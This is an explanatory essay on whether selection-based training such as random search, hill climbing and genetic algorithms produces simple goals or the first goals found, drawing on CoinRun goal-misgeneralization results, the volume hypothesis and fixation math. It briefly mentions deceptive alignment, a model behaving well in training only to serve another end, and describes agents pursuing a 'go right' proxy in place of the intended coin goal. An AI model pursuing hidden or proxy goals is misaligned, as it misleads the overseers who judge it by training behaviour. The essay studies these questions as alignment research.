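# Whether selection-based training favors simple goals or the goals found first

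## Selection-based training and two accounts of how goals form

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on their parameters, a list of numbers that can run to many billions. Training means finding good values for these parameters, usually by gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the network's error, and gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

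Selection-based training skips that calculation. It produces variants of a system, scores each variant as a whole, and keeps or reweights the better ones. The score is called the variant's fitness, a term from biology. Because the method uses only this score, it also works where no usable derivative exists, such as when the only feedback is the final result of a game. Optimizers that use function values but never derivatives are called zeroth-order methods.

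*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) reports using a simple evolutionary method to train networks with over four million parameters. The networks played Atari games from raw pixels roughly as well as those trained with the main gradient-based methods of the time. Many researchers had assumed that simple evolutionary methods would fail on large networks. *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (Gupta, 2026) notes that a related method, the evolution strategy, has recently returned as a practical way to fine-tune large language models.

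A system produced by selection-based training may behave as if it has a goal, and that goal may differ from the one its designers intended. One view is that training produces the simplest goal that earns a good score. The rival view is that it produces whichever workable goal appeared first and persisted.

### In what sense a trained system has a goal

The best-known experiments on this use CoinRun, a small platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent (the system that chooses the moves) starts at the far left of a level and a single coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the agent on contact. The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin.

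Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then tested them on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually straight past the coin. Their skills carried over to the new levels but no longer reliably got them the coin. The result was the same across several training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

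To describe such cases, Langosco and colleagues separate the intended objective, the reward the designers train on, from the behavioral objective, the reward the agent appears to optimize once conditions change. A broken agent also earns low reward, so their definition also tests whether the agent is optimizing anything at all. It compares two explanations of the agent's path through the game, written τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over the possible reward functions. p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low in the new setting and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

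This definition is based on behavior, and the same behavior can fit more than one goal. An agent that runs to the end of the level might be trying to move right or to reach the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these two goals, and the results favored "move right". The claim that the agent does not care about the coin also needs a baseline, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from better avoidance of lava and monsters. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin a little less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so they may have been weakly drawn to coins.

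A goal can persist through training only if its goal representation persists. A goal representation is the internal structure that determines which outcomes a system steers toward, including in situations it never met in training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger 2022), a talk about gradient descent, describes what one might look like. The network contains a coin detector, and its choice of action depends on that detector. The detector is part of the model, but the training process computes the reward outside the model, which may contain no information about the reward early in training. If the detector is faulty, the agent will go toward whatever triggers it.

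A proxy goal scores well in training because it correlates with the intended goal, but that correlation can fail outside training. Two systems can earn identical scores on every training level and still have different goal representations, so scores alone are not enough to determine which one training has produced. A single agent can also learn more than one proxy. Langosco and colleagues found that the component of an agent that picks actions and the component that estimates future reward had learned different ones.

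All these agents learned through PPO, a standard gradient-based method. The experiments show that proxy goals form and can persist across random seeds, but not that selection would produce the same goals.

### Four procedures

The simplest way to train by selection is Guess and Check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version in which the trainer fixes a probability distribution over parameter settings, such as a bell curve around zero for each parameter, and a threshold for the training error. The trainer then draws complete settings independently from the distribution until one meets the threshold, and keeps that one. This is statistically equivalent to a single draw from the original distribution restricted to the settings that pass.

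Each draw in Guess and Check is independent of earlier draws. The chance of finding a given passing solution therefore depends only on its volume, which is the share of the parameter space, weighted by the sampling distribution, that implements it. Guess and Check is hopeless for training big networks, but it is a very useful baseline because its results don't depend on history.

Hill climbing by mutation does have a history. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, describe it for a single network:

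1. Start from some parameter setting and compute its loss, meaning its error on the training task.
2. Add a small random number to every parameter.
3. Compute the loss again, and either accept the mutated network or go back to the old one.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The strictest rule accepts a mutation only if the loss does not rise. A looser rule always accepts improvements, and accepts a change that raises the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the rule is. As β grows without limit, the looser rule becomes the strict one. The choice of rule affects whether an early goal can trap the search. Under the strict rule, the search cannot cross a stretch of worse settings to reach a better goal unless a single mutation jumps the whole stretch.

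A genetic algorithm works on a population, and Such and colleagues used a deliberately simple version with 1,000 networks. In each generation, the algorithm scores every network and selects the top scorers as parents. It then fills the next generation by repeatedly copying a randomly chosen parent and adding random noise to the copy's parameters. One place is reserved for an unmutated copy of the best network so far, which is called elitism. Because game scores are noisy, Such and colleagues played the ten leading networks through 30 extra episodes each before choosing the best. Their version left out crossover, which many genetic algorithms use to combine the parameters of two or more parents.

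Two goals can exist at once in different members of a population and compete for places in the next generation. The algorithm copies whole networks, so offspring inherit a goal representation intact apart from the noise. Good enough behavior can also appear very early. On two of the 13 Atari games, Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm beat the final score of DQN, a prominent gradient-based method, in its first generation, which is little more than a batch of random guesses.

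An evolution strategy looks similar from outside but keeps only one model. Gupta divides each update into three operations, which are perturbing, scoring and combining. The trainer makes many copies of the current model, adds different random noise to each, and scores them all. It then sums the perturbations, weighting each by a value that depends on its copy's reward (in the most common scheme, on how far that reward is above or below the average). The trainer moves the model by the result, discards the copies, and starts the next round from the new position. In Gupta's physical analogy, each copy is a particle whose mass is its reward, and with a large population the model moves toward the swarm's center of mass.

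An evolution strategy combines all its copies in a weighted sum instead of selecting some to reproduce, so a new goal that arises in one copy reaches the next round only as one contribution to that sum. This has led to some disagreement about how to classify the method. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the family in terms of genotypes, mutation and fitness, whereas Such and colleagues count evolution strategies among the gradient-based methods because the weighted sum approximates a gradient. Both descriptions are fair. The method counts as selection-based training in the sense used here because it weights whole copies by their scores and needs no backpropagation, but there is no reason to expect it to affect goals the way a genetic algorithm does.

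### Early proxies or a static preference

Hubinger gives two accounts of which model gradient descent produces when several possible models do equally well in training. His larger subject is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training only as a means to some other end, but the accounts don't depend on it.

On the first account, path dependence is high, so different training runs can produce very different models. Predicting the outcome means tracking which structures have to exist before others can form, how many changes a given model requires, and how much each change improves performance. Early in training, the network picks up many proxies. In CoinRun, for example, heading right earns reward almost at once. Refining "right" into "coin" after that improves performance very little, since the coin is at the right-hand end anyway. The crude proxy can therefore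 survive for a long time and shape what forms later.

The other account assumes low path dependence, meaning that similar training processes reach essentially the same solution whatever happens early on. A fixed bias of the training process is then enough to predict that solution. Hubinger usually suggests that this bias is toward simplicity.

Hubinger cited evidence for both accounts. Two findings suggest that the outcome depends on the path training takes. Separate fine-tuning runs of BERT, a language model, on the same data sometimes generalized quite differently to other tasks, and reinforcement learning runs are known to succeed or fail depending on the random seed. As evidence that training favors simple solutions, he cited grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues,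 who found that gradient descent reaches roughly the same solutions as random sampling would if one kept only the samples that perform well.

Each piece of evidence for low path dependence has a weakness. A listener pointed out that the grokking disappears without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that the experimenters had added, and Hubinger agreed that the penalty was mostly responsible for the effect. The comparison with random sampling depends on the amount of training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. In 2022, Hubinger leaned only slightly toward low path dependence, and he said that the two accounts do not cover every possibility.

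Low path dependence means that *some* fixed property of the finished solution predicts the outcome, but that property need not be simplicity. Hubinger analyzes two candidates, simplicity and speed. Simplicity, in his sense, is how little it takes to specify an algorithm in the network's weights, while speed is how little computation the algorithm needs when it runs. He picks them because researchers know how to reason about them, and grants that other biases certainly exist. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call an inductive bias "closed form" if one can compare two finished circuits by inspection and tell which is the more likely result. The rule for comparing them might only count each circuit's parts, or it might combine that count with penalties for depth and bonuses for modular design.

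Simplicity can be an awkward explanation for the goal an agent learns, as one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments shows. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, which looks like a fixed preference for color over shape. Before seeing that result, it would be hard to say whether "yellow" is a simpler goal than "diagonal line".

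Selection brings in another static property, fitness. If a population evolves for so long that the highest-scoring goal always takes over, wherever the run began, we can predict the result perfectly without knowing the path, and simplicity plays no part in it. A simplicity prior, strictly defined, is a tendency to end with solutions that have short descriptions *among those that score equally well*.

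### Consistency over time and between runs

Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details and dynamics of its training. They suspect it is a cluster of properties, and they reduce it to two measurements. Consistency over time is how well a model's state halfway through training predicts the final model. Consistency between runs is how well the result of one run predicts the result of another with slightly different settings.

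If goals are consistent over time, a developer can inspect a half-trained model, while it is still fairly simple, and expect the findings to hold at the end of training. If goals are consistent between training runs, a laboratory can learn something about its own systems from another laboratory's findings.

Placing path dependence on a single scale from "high" to "low" assumes a tradeoff between the two kinds of consistency, in which early goals that persist go with results that vary from run to run. Hebbar and Hubinger say they do not know whether this tradeoff holds. It would fail if one proxy were far easier to find than anything else, because every run would find that proxy first and, if nothing later dislodged it, end with it. Someone who compared only the finished runs would conclude that the path did not matter, even though each run had kept the first goal it found.

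The discussion under Hebbar and Hubinger's post considered a similar case. One commenter had trained a small network on toy data with a penalty on its parameters for about the first 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The early penalty changed how the network divided up its inputs, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 steps. He concluded that almost all ordinary runs might reach the same end state even though a modest early change would send training to a different one. His opponent accepted that this was probably possible but declined to call it path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference across ordinary runs. Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence in terms of sensitivity, so their definition supports the first commenter. A hundred matching runs are therefore weak evidence against lock-in, in which an early solution persists because training cannot reach or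 retain a better or simpler one within its budget. A better test would start some runs with a different goal already in place and see whether training returns them to the usual one.

### A worked example with two goals

Suppose an agent trains in a game like CoinRun, on levels where the coin nearly always lies at the right-hand end. Either "go right" (P, for proxy) or "reach the coin" (T, for the true or intended goal) would serve it well as a goal. An agent with neither goal has the baseline fitness of 1.00.

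| Variant | Fitness | Chance per random draw or mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goal | 1.00 | (the starting point) |
| P, "go right" | 1.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| T, "reach the coin" | 1.10 | 1 in 10 million |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real system. T does better than P because in a few levels the coin is not at the right-hand end. If it were there in every level, the two goals would have equal fitness. T beats P by just under 5%, about the same margin by which P beats the baseline, but P is 1,000 times easier to find.

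P is plausibly easier to find than T. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than intended goals, because a proxy may rest on simpler features or may provide feedback more often. But the factor of 1,000 is an assumption, and so is using the same figure for random draws and mutations. In a real network, the chance that a mutation produces T would depend heavily on what the network already does. A mutation is presumably much more likely to produce T in an agent that already has a coin detector for some other purpose than in one that has none.

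The example also doesn't show how often real agents end up with P. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, their agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. The proxy was harder to shift in a maze game, where agents that had learned to head for the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until the target's region was quite large. "Nearly always" may therefore allow enough variety to teach the intended goal in one environment but not in another, at least under gradient descent.

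P is a simpler goal than T by any ordinary measure, and a search will probably find it first. A run that ends with P therefore fits both views about selection equally well. The two views differ on what happens once T has appeared, and on where a run ends if it starts with T.

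## Random search and the volume of simple solutions

The draws in Guess and Check are independent, so no early goal can persist or be displaced by a later one. Training ends with whatever goal the first passing draw has, and a short calculation gives the odds of each goal.

### The first passing draw

Call the distribution that the trainer draws from the prior. Let p be the probability that a single draw passes, and p_G the probability that it passes and also has goal G. The search ends with G at draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k passes with goal G. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(k−1) p_G. Summing over every possible k gives

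p_G × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = p_G / p,

which is the probability of G under the prior, given that the draw passes. The search takes 1/p draws on average, but its length has no bearing on the goal. A search that succeeds on its third draw has the same odds of ending with G as one that succeeds on its millionth. For this learner, "found first" and "favored by the prior" mean the same thing.

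A random search can end only with a goal that meets the pass mark, and the prior determines how likely each of those goals is. Suppose the trainer of the CoinRun-like agent sets the pass mark at a fitness of 1.05. "Go right" (P) and "reach the coin" (T) both pass, and each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing P and a 1 in 10 million chance of producing T. The search therefore ends with P about 1,000 times as often as with T, after 10,000 draws on average. If the trainer raises the pass mark to 1.10 and keeps the same prior, only T passes, so the search always ends with T but takes 10 million draws on average.

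A trainer could instead make a fixed number of draws, n, and keep the best one. P will usually turn up first, but the trainer discards it as soon as T appears. The chance of at least one T in n draws is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ.

| Draws | Ends with neither | Ends with P | Ends with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | almost never | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | almost never | 37% | 63% |
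| 100 million | almost never | 0.005% | 99.995% |

With a small budget, best-of-n selection behaves like Guess and Check with a low pass mark. With a large budget, it picks the fittest candidate, and P gains no advantage from being simpler or from being found first.

If the coin instead lies at the right-hand end in every level, P and T have equal fitness. A hundred million draws would contain about 10,000 copies of P and 10 of T, all tied for the best score. If the trainer picks among them at random, it picks T in about one of every 1,001 searches, and searching longer doesn't improve T's odds. If P has more volume because it is simpler, this bias toward P is a simplicity prior in the strict sense.

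Noisy scores also help P. The highest score among 10,000 copies of P will exceed P's true fitness by more than the highest score among 10 copies of T exceeds T's. If the noise follows a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 0.02 is enough to cancel T's advantage of 0.05. The goal with more volume can win even when it is slightly worse, because it has more chances to get a lucky score.

### Why simple functions have more volume

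The factor of 1,000 between P and T was an assumption, but simpler functions should generally have more volume. Many parameter settings make a network compute the same function, and simple functions tend to leave more parameters free.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows how this works with a construction that uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The construction embeds a small network in a much larger one and sets the biases of the extra units so low that these units always output zero. The weights leading out of the extra units can then take any value, because they only multiply zero. The small network's weights and some of the weights leading into the extra units have to stay near their original values, but most of the large network's weights are free.

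As a rough model, suppose that a function requires k weights to each lie within a particular tenth of their range and leaves all the others free. A random draw then implements it with probability 10^(−k). That is 1 in 10,000 for four weights and 1 in 10 million for seven, which are the figures for P and T. Three extra constrained weights could therefore account for the whole factor of 1,000.

The general form of this relationship is an upper bound on the probability that a random draw implements the function f:

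P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

K(f), the description length of f, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f. No procedure can compute K exactly, so researchers usually estimate it by compressing the function's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the architecture and the sampling distribution but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit halves the maximum probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. Pakman and colleagues credit Pérez, Louis and Camargo (2019) with theoretical and experimental evidence for an exponential relation of this kind.

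The bound is only an upper limit. It rules out common functions with very long descriptions, but a function with a short description can still be rare. K(f) also measures the complexity of the whole network's function, which may be simple or complex for reasons unrelated to how the network represents its goal.

### Architectures with other biases

The constants in the bound allow large differences between architectures. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured these differences without training any networks. They gave networks random weights, computed each network's output on a regular grid of inputs, and treated the result as a picture. They measured the picture's complexity by how much fine detail it contained, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

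Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. In networks built from tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both. Layer normalization and residual connections, two standard components, pushed networks toward simplicity. Complexity tended to increase when networks multiplied internal signals together, as the attention layers in language models do. Adding width did not affect complexity.

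Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward low frequencies. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it useless in practice. Guess and Check would still return whichever passing function had the most volume, but that function would not tend to be simple. The link between volume and simplicity therefore depends on the network's design. Teney and colleagues suggest that designs biased toward simplicity became popular because they suit real-world data.

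The same bias shows up in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A GPT-2 model with random weights generates fairly repetitive, compressible text, and changing its activation functions changes how complex the text is.

Another of their experiments tested for path dependence. They started gradient descent from a complex solution, in an architecture biased toward simplicity, and training did not end in a complex solution. This result may not extend beyond small networks trained with gradient descent.

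### The dispute over the volume hypothesis

If simple functions fill most of the parameter space and usually predict new data well, then random search should produce networks that generalize, meaning they perform well on examples they never saw in training. The volume hypothesis is that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize take up much more volume than those that don't. If this holds and gradient descent also finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, then results about either random search or gradient descent should carry over to the other.

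The claim about gradient descent came first, and Hubinger cited it as evidence for low path dependence. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. For many functions, they compared how often SGD ended at the function with the function's share of the prior among all functions that fit the data. This share is the function's Bayesian posterior probability, and Guess and Check samples functions with exactly this probability. The two probabilities correlated well, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like a Bayesian sampler and isn't itself the main source of the bias toward simple functions. Pakman and colleagues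 object that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, and does not apply directly to networks used in practice.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the idea by training networks with several gradient-free optimizers, including Guess and Check. When training examples were few, these optimizers reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. For Guess and Check, they drew every weight of LeNet, a small image network, at random from between −1 and 1, and tested it on separating two classes of images.

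The tasks had to be small because the number of guesses that Guess and Check needs grows rapidly with the amount of data. A function that labels images at random fits n two-class examples with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and about 1 in 4 billion for 32.

Teney and colleagues accept this result but attribute it to the network's design. They reproduced it with a different loss function, but not when they replaced the standard network with their unbiased one. Standard networks also have bad solutions that fit the data, but random sampling rarely finds them.

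Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 LeNet networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check reached 82.8%. With a standard, properly scaled initialization, SGD reached 96.3%.

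Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients are close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then practically stops, leaving the boundary between the classes very close to some of the training images. Guess and Check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network predicts.

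The random networks in this experiment did far better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the prior clearly helped. But the solutions that SGD found with a good initialization were better than the typical passing solution, and Peleg and Hein infer that these better solutions occupy only a small volume. Making the networks wider improved SGD and left Guess and Check mostly unaffected, while making them deeper worsened both.

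### Width, depth and the amount of data

Alexander and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which they could prove results. The learner has to reconstruct a matrix, a table of numbers, from a limited number of measurements. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that each row combines the same few patterns in different proportions. The "network" is a product of weight matrices, with an optional activation function between them.

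The first theorem covers activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or no activation. As the width grows with everything else fixed, the chance that a passing draw generalizes approaches the chance that an arbitrary draw generalizes. For a bell-curve prior, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. In the limit, Guess and Check does no better than a single draw that ignores the training data, because the entries of a very wide product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent does generalize in a setting of this kind, with two layers and no activation function.

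Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, the simplest kind of matrix apart from zero. If the true matrix also has rank one, the prior happens to favor the right answer. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance that a passing draw generalizes badly then falls at least as fast as 1/depth. This theorem needs much stronger assumptions, including no activation function, suitably informative measurements, and a rescaling that keeps the product at a constant size. Both theorems contain unspecified constants, so they guarantee something only for networks that are wide or deep enough.

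Greater depth improved Guess and Check in matrix factorization but made it worse in Peleg and Hein's image networks, and it made random tanh networks more complex in Teney and colleagues' measurements. These results are compatible because the networks and targets differ, but we can't draw a general rule from them about whether larger networks strengthen a simplicity prior.

Physicists can estimate volume without waiting for random draws to pass. They define the entropy of a set of parameter settings as the logarithm of its volume, and estimate it with methods designed for physical systems. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied this approach to a small network that learned a simple spiral dataset. Among settings with zero training error, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with network depth. Yang and colleagues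 (2026) found a similar advantage in many larger models. According to Pakman and colleagues' description of those results, the typical solution at low training loss often generalized as well as or better than a highly optimized SGD solution. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Peleg and Hein had found a clear advantage for SGD, while Yang and colleagues often found none. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two groups had used very different amounts of data, since Peleg and Hein never used more than 32 training examples. To study the range in between, they used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The task was to sort images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes.

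Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change with a probability that favors combinations which, on the current estimate, few settings have.
3. Raise the estimate for whichever combination the network now has, which makes the search less likely to return there.
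4. Repeat until the search visits all the combinations about equally often, then continue with smaller corrections.

The longest runs took hundreds of hours. At the end, one can look only at the settings that classify every training image correctly and read off the test accuracy that most of them share. Pakman and colleagues use this peak as the accuracy of random sampling. They did not draw networks at random and test them, which would have been infeasible. For their base model on MNIST, they report:

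| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The base model's gap on Fashion-MNIST also fell, from 27.1 points to 9.1. But with a deeper network on MNIST, the gap fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. The gap never closed, and with 600 images gradient descent was still between 5 and 14 points ahead.

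Pakman and colleagues explain the trend by noting that when examples are scarce, a great many settings fit them, and these settings vary widely in how well they generalize. Gradient descent finds unusually good ones. More data rules out some settings and leaves the rest more alike, so the typical one gets closer to what gradient descent finds. This could plausibly reconcile the earlier studies, but Yang and colleagues also used different networks and a different method, and the claim that the gap keeps shrinking beyond 600 images is an extrapolation.

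The newest theoretical result is a theorem that Madhow and Wang published in October 2026. It concerns a learner that picks uniformly at random from all the parameter settings that fit the training data. The network has ReLU units, width W and depth D, and each weight lies between −M and M, for some M ≥ 1. A setting fits the data if the network's output is within a small tolerance τ of the correct value on all n training examples.

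The theorem assumes that the training labels are exact values of some function f. It also assumes that a smaller network, with width w less than W, depth d no greater than D and weights in the same range, stays within τ/2 of f on every input that can occur. Then, with high probability, the chance that the learner misses f by more than τ on a new input is at most of the order of

wdWD / n,

leaving out logarithmic factors and treating the number of inputs and outputs as fixed. A network of this size has roughly W²D parameters, so the data requirement grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. It also depends on the *smallest* network that can explain the data, although the learner itself pays no attention to size. The proof relies on the construction with the switched-off units. One small network guarantees a huge volume of large networks that behave almost identically, and this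 outweighs the volume of fitting networks that generalize badly.

An extension allows an adversary to corrupt some of the labels. If the number of corrupted labels is small compared with n, the learner still matches f on most inputs, even though it must also fit the false labels. If the corrupted labels are a constant share of the data, the error bound no longer goes to zero as n grows.

This is consistent with Alexander and colleagues' proof that width ruins Guess and Check. Madhow and Wang's bound also gets worse as W grows, and if the amount of data stays fixed, it eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The two theorems also cover different activation functions. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic. They chose it to isolate the architecture's contribution without any bias from the optimizer.

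### Measuring volume in a trained network

Random draws can't find a trained network of any practical size. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study Pythia 31M, a language model that is tiny by current standards, and estimate that a random initialization would behave like the trained model about once in 10^360,000,000 tries.

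To get such a figure, they start at the trained network and move in a random direction until its behavior changes by more than a set amount. They measure the change by comparing the probabilities that the original and altered networks assign to possible outputs. After repeating this in many directions, they combine the distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution the network's initial weights came from.

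A region in millions of dimensions may stretch very far in a few directions that account for most of its volume. Random directions almost always miss them, so the plain estimate is too small, typically by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often along directions that training statistics suggest are flat. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

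The comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for failing on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller local volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, until it began to overfit after about 30,000 steps. Local volume also shrank during normal training, as the networks learned more.

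These findings fit the volume hypothesis, but Scherlis and Belrose doubt its strongest form, in which training samples exactly from the prior conditioned on the data. They prefer a weaker version, in which the chance of ending up in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of the larger basin around it, but the optimizer may favor some parts of that basin over others.

The chance that Guess and Check finds a function depends on the function's total volume, whereas local volume measures only the region around one network. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a kind of solution can have a large total volume even if each of its regions is small, as long as there are enough of them. Guess and Check could therefore be less likely to find a goal that occupies one broad region than a goal spread across millions of narrow ones.

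### Test accuracy and goals

The experiments on the volume hypothesis measure a network's accuracy on new examples of the kind it trained on. They don't measure which goal a system has, and a network with either P or T would count as generalizing well. The guarantee in Madhow and Wang's theorem likewise covers only new inputs from the training distribution.

Pakman and colleagues describe a standard argument about Guess and Check that shows why this matters. If a random draw finds the target function with probability p, the search tries around 1/p functions before finding it, and the data needed to rule out the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For T, 1/p is 10 million. If every wrong function had an even chance of failing each test, 24 tests would eliminate nearly all of them.

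However, P fails far less often than that. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in 2% of levels, P has a 62% chance of getting through 24 random levels without failing. The argument holds for functions whose errors are unsystematic, but a proxy goal fails only in situations that are rare in training. Simplicity can even make the problem worse, because a simple proxy has more volume than a complex intended goal and passes most of the tests.

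Pakman and colleagues make a related criticism of the volume hypothesis. How well a solution generalizes depends on the test data as well as on the solution and the training set. On this view, the same prior can help on one test and hurt on another. They regard simplicity bias as the more basic idea and the volume of good solutions as one of its consequences.

An experiment by Teney and colleagues comes closer to the choice between a proxy and an intended target. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits placed next to a band of color. The correct answer rose with both the digit and the intensity of the color, so a network could score well by using either one. They then tested each network on images where only one of the two still predicted the answer. Networks with a strong bias toward simplicity relied on the color, which is the easier feature. Networks with a moderate bias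 toward complexity were best at using the digit, and those with a stronger bias toward complexity did worse. Changing the architecture therefore changed which feature the networks used, even though the training data stayed the same. But these networks learned by gradient descent, and a preference for color over digits is much simpler than a goal that steers an agent through a game.

Networks with equal test accuracy can also differ because of how they were trained. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained with AdamW, a common gradient-based optimizer. Both groups had learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorize new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

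None of these studies directly tested the volume of goals, which would mean sampling many agents that pass in training, moving the coin, and counting how many still run to the right. The count would apply only to the prior that produced the agents. Random changes to a pretrained model, for example, sample a very different set of solutions than random weights do.

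## Search by mutation and which goal is found first

Guess and Check draws every candidate from scratch, while hill climbing and genetic algorithms make small random changes to existing systems. This affects how likely training is to produce a given goal in two ways. In a population, a new goal begins in a single network and has to spread to others before it matters. The goals likely to appear also depend on what the current networks already do.

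### Appearing and spreading

The Moran process is a standard model of how a variant spreads through a population of fixed size N. At each step, one member reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a member chosen at random. Suppose one network acquires a new goal that gives it relative fitness r (its fitness divided by that of the others). If no further mutations occur, the number of networks with this goal changes by at most one per step until it reaches 0 or N. Biologists call it fixation when the number reaches N, so that the whole population descends from the network that first acquired the goal.

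The chance of fixation follows from a short argument, which *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) reviews. Let x_i be the chance of fixation when i members have the goal, so that x_0 = 0 and x_N = 1. Whatever the value of i, the goal is r times as likely to gain a member at the next step as to lose one. As a result, each extra member raises the chance of fixation by 1/r times as much as the previous one did. The first member raises it from 0 to x_1, and all N increases together must add up to 1:

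x_1 × [1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)] = 1.

Summing the series gives the chance that a single mutant takes over:

x_1 = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−N)).

If r = 1, every term in the series is 1 and the chance is 1/N. If r is above 1 and the population is large, r^(−N) is practically zero and the chance is close to 1 − 1/r, the limit that *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) gives. An improvement of 5% therefore has less than a 5% chance of taking over. While only one copy of a good mutation exists, that copy is almost as likely to be replaced as to reproduce, so most good mutations disappear within a few generations.

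We can imagine a population of 1,000 networks that start with neither of the two goals from the CoinRun-like example, "go right" (P) and "reach the coin" (T). Each generation has 1,000 births, and a mutation can occur at each birth.

| | P, "go right" | T, "reach the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fitness | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| New mutants per generation | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that a mutant takes over | 4.76% | 9.09% |
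| Average wait for a mutant that takes over | 210 generations | 110,000 generations |

P takes over first about 524 times as often as T. T has twice P's advantage, which almost doubles its chance of spreading, but P appears 1,000 times as often. In about 98% of runs, T doesn't appear before the P mutant that goes on to take over, so selection cannot favor T.

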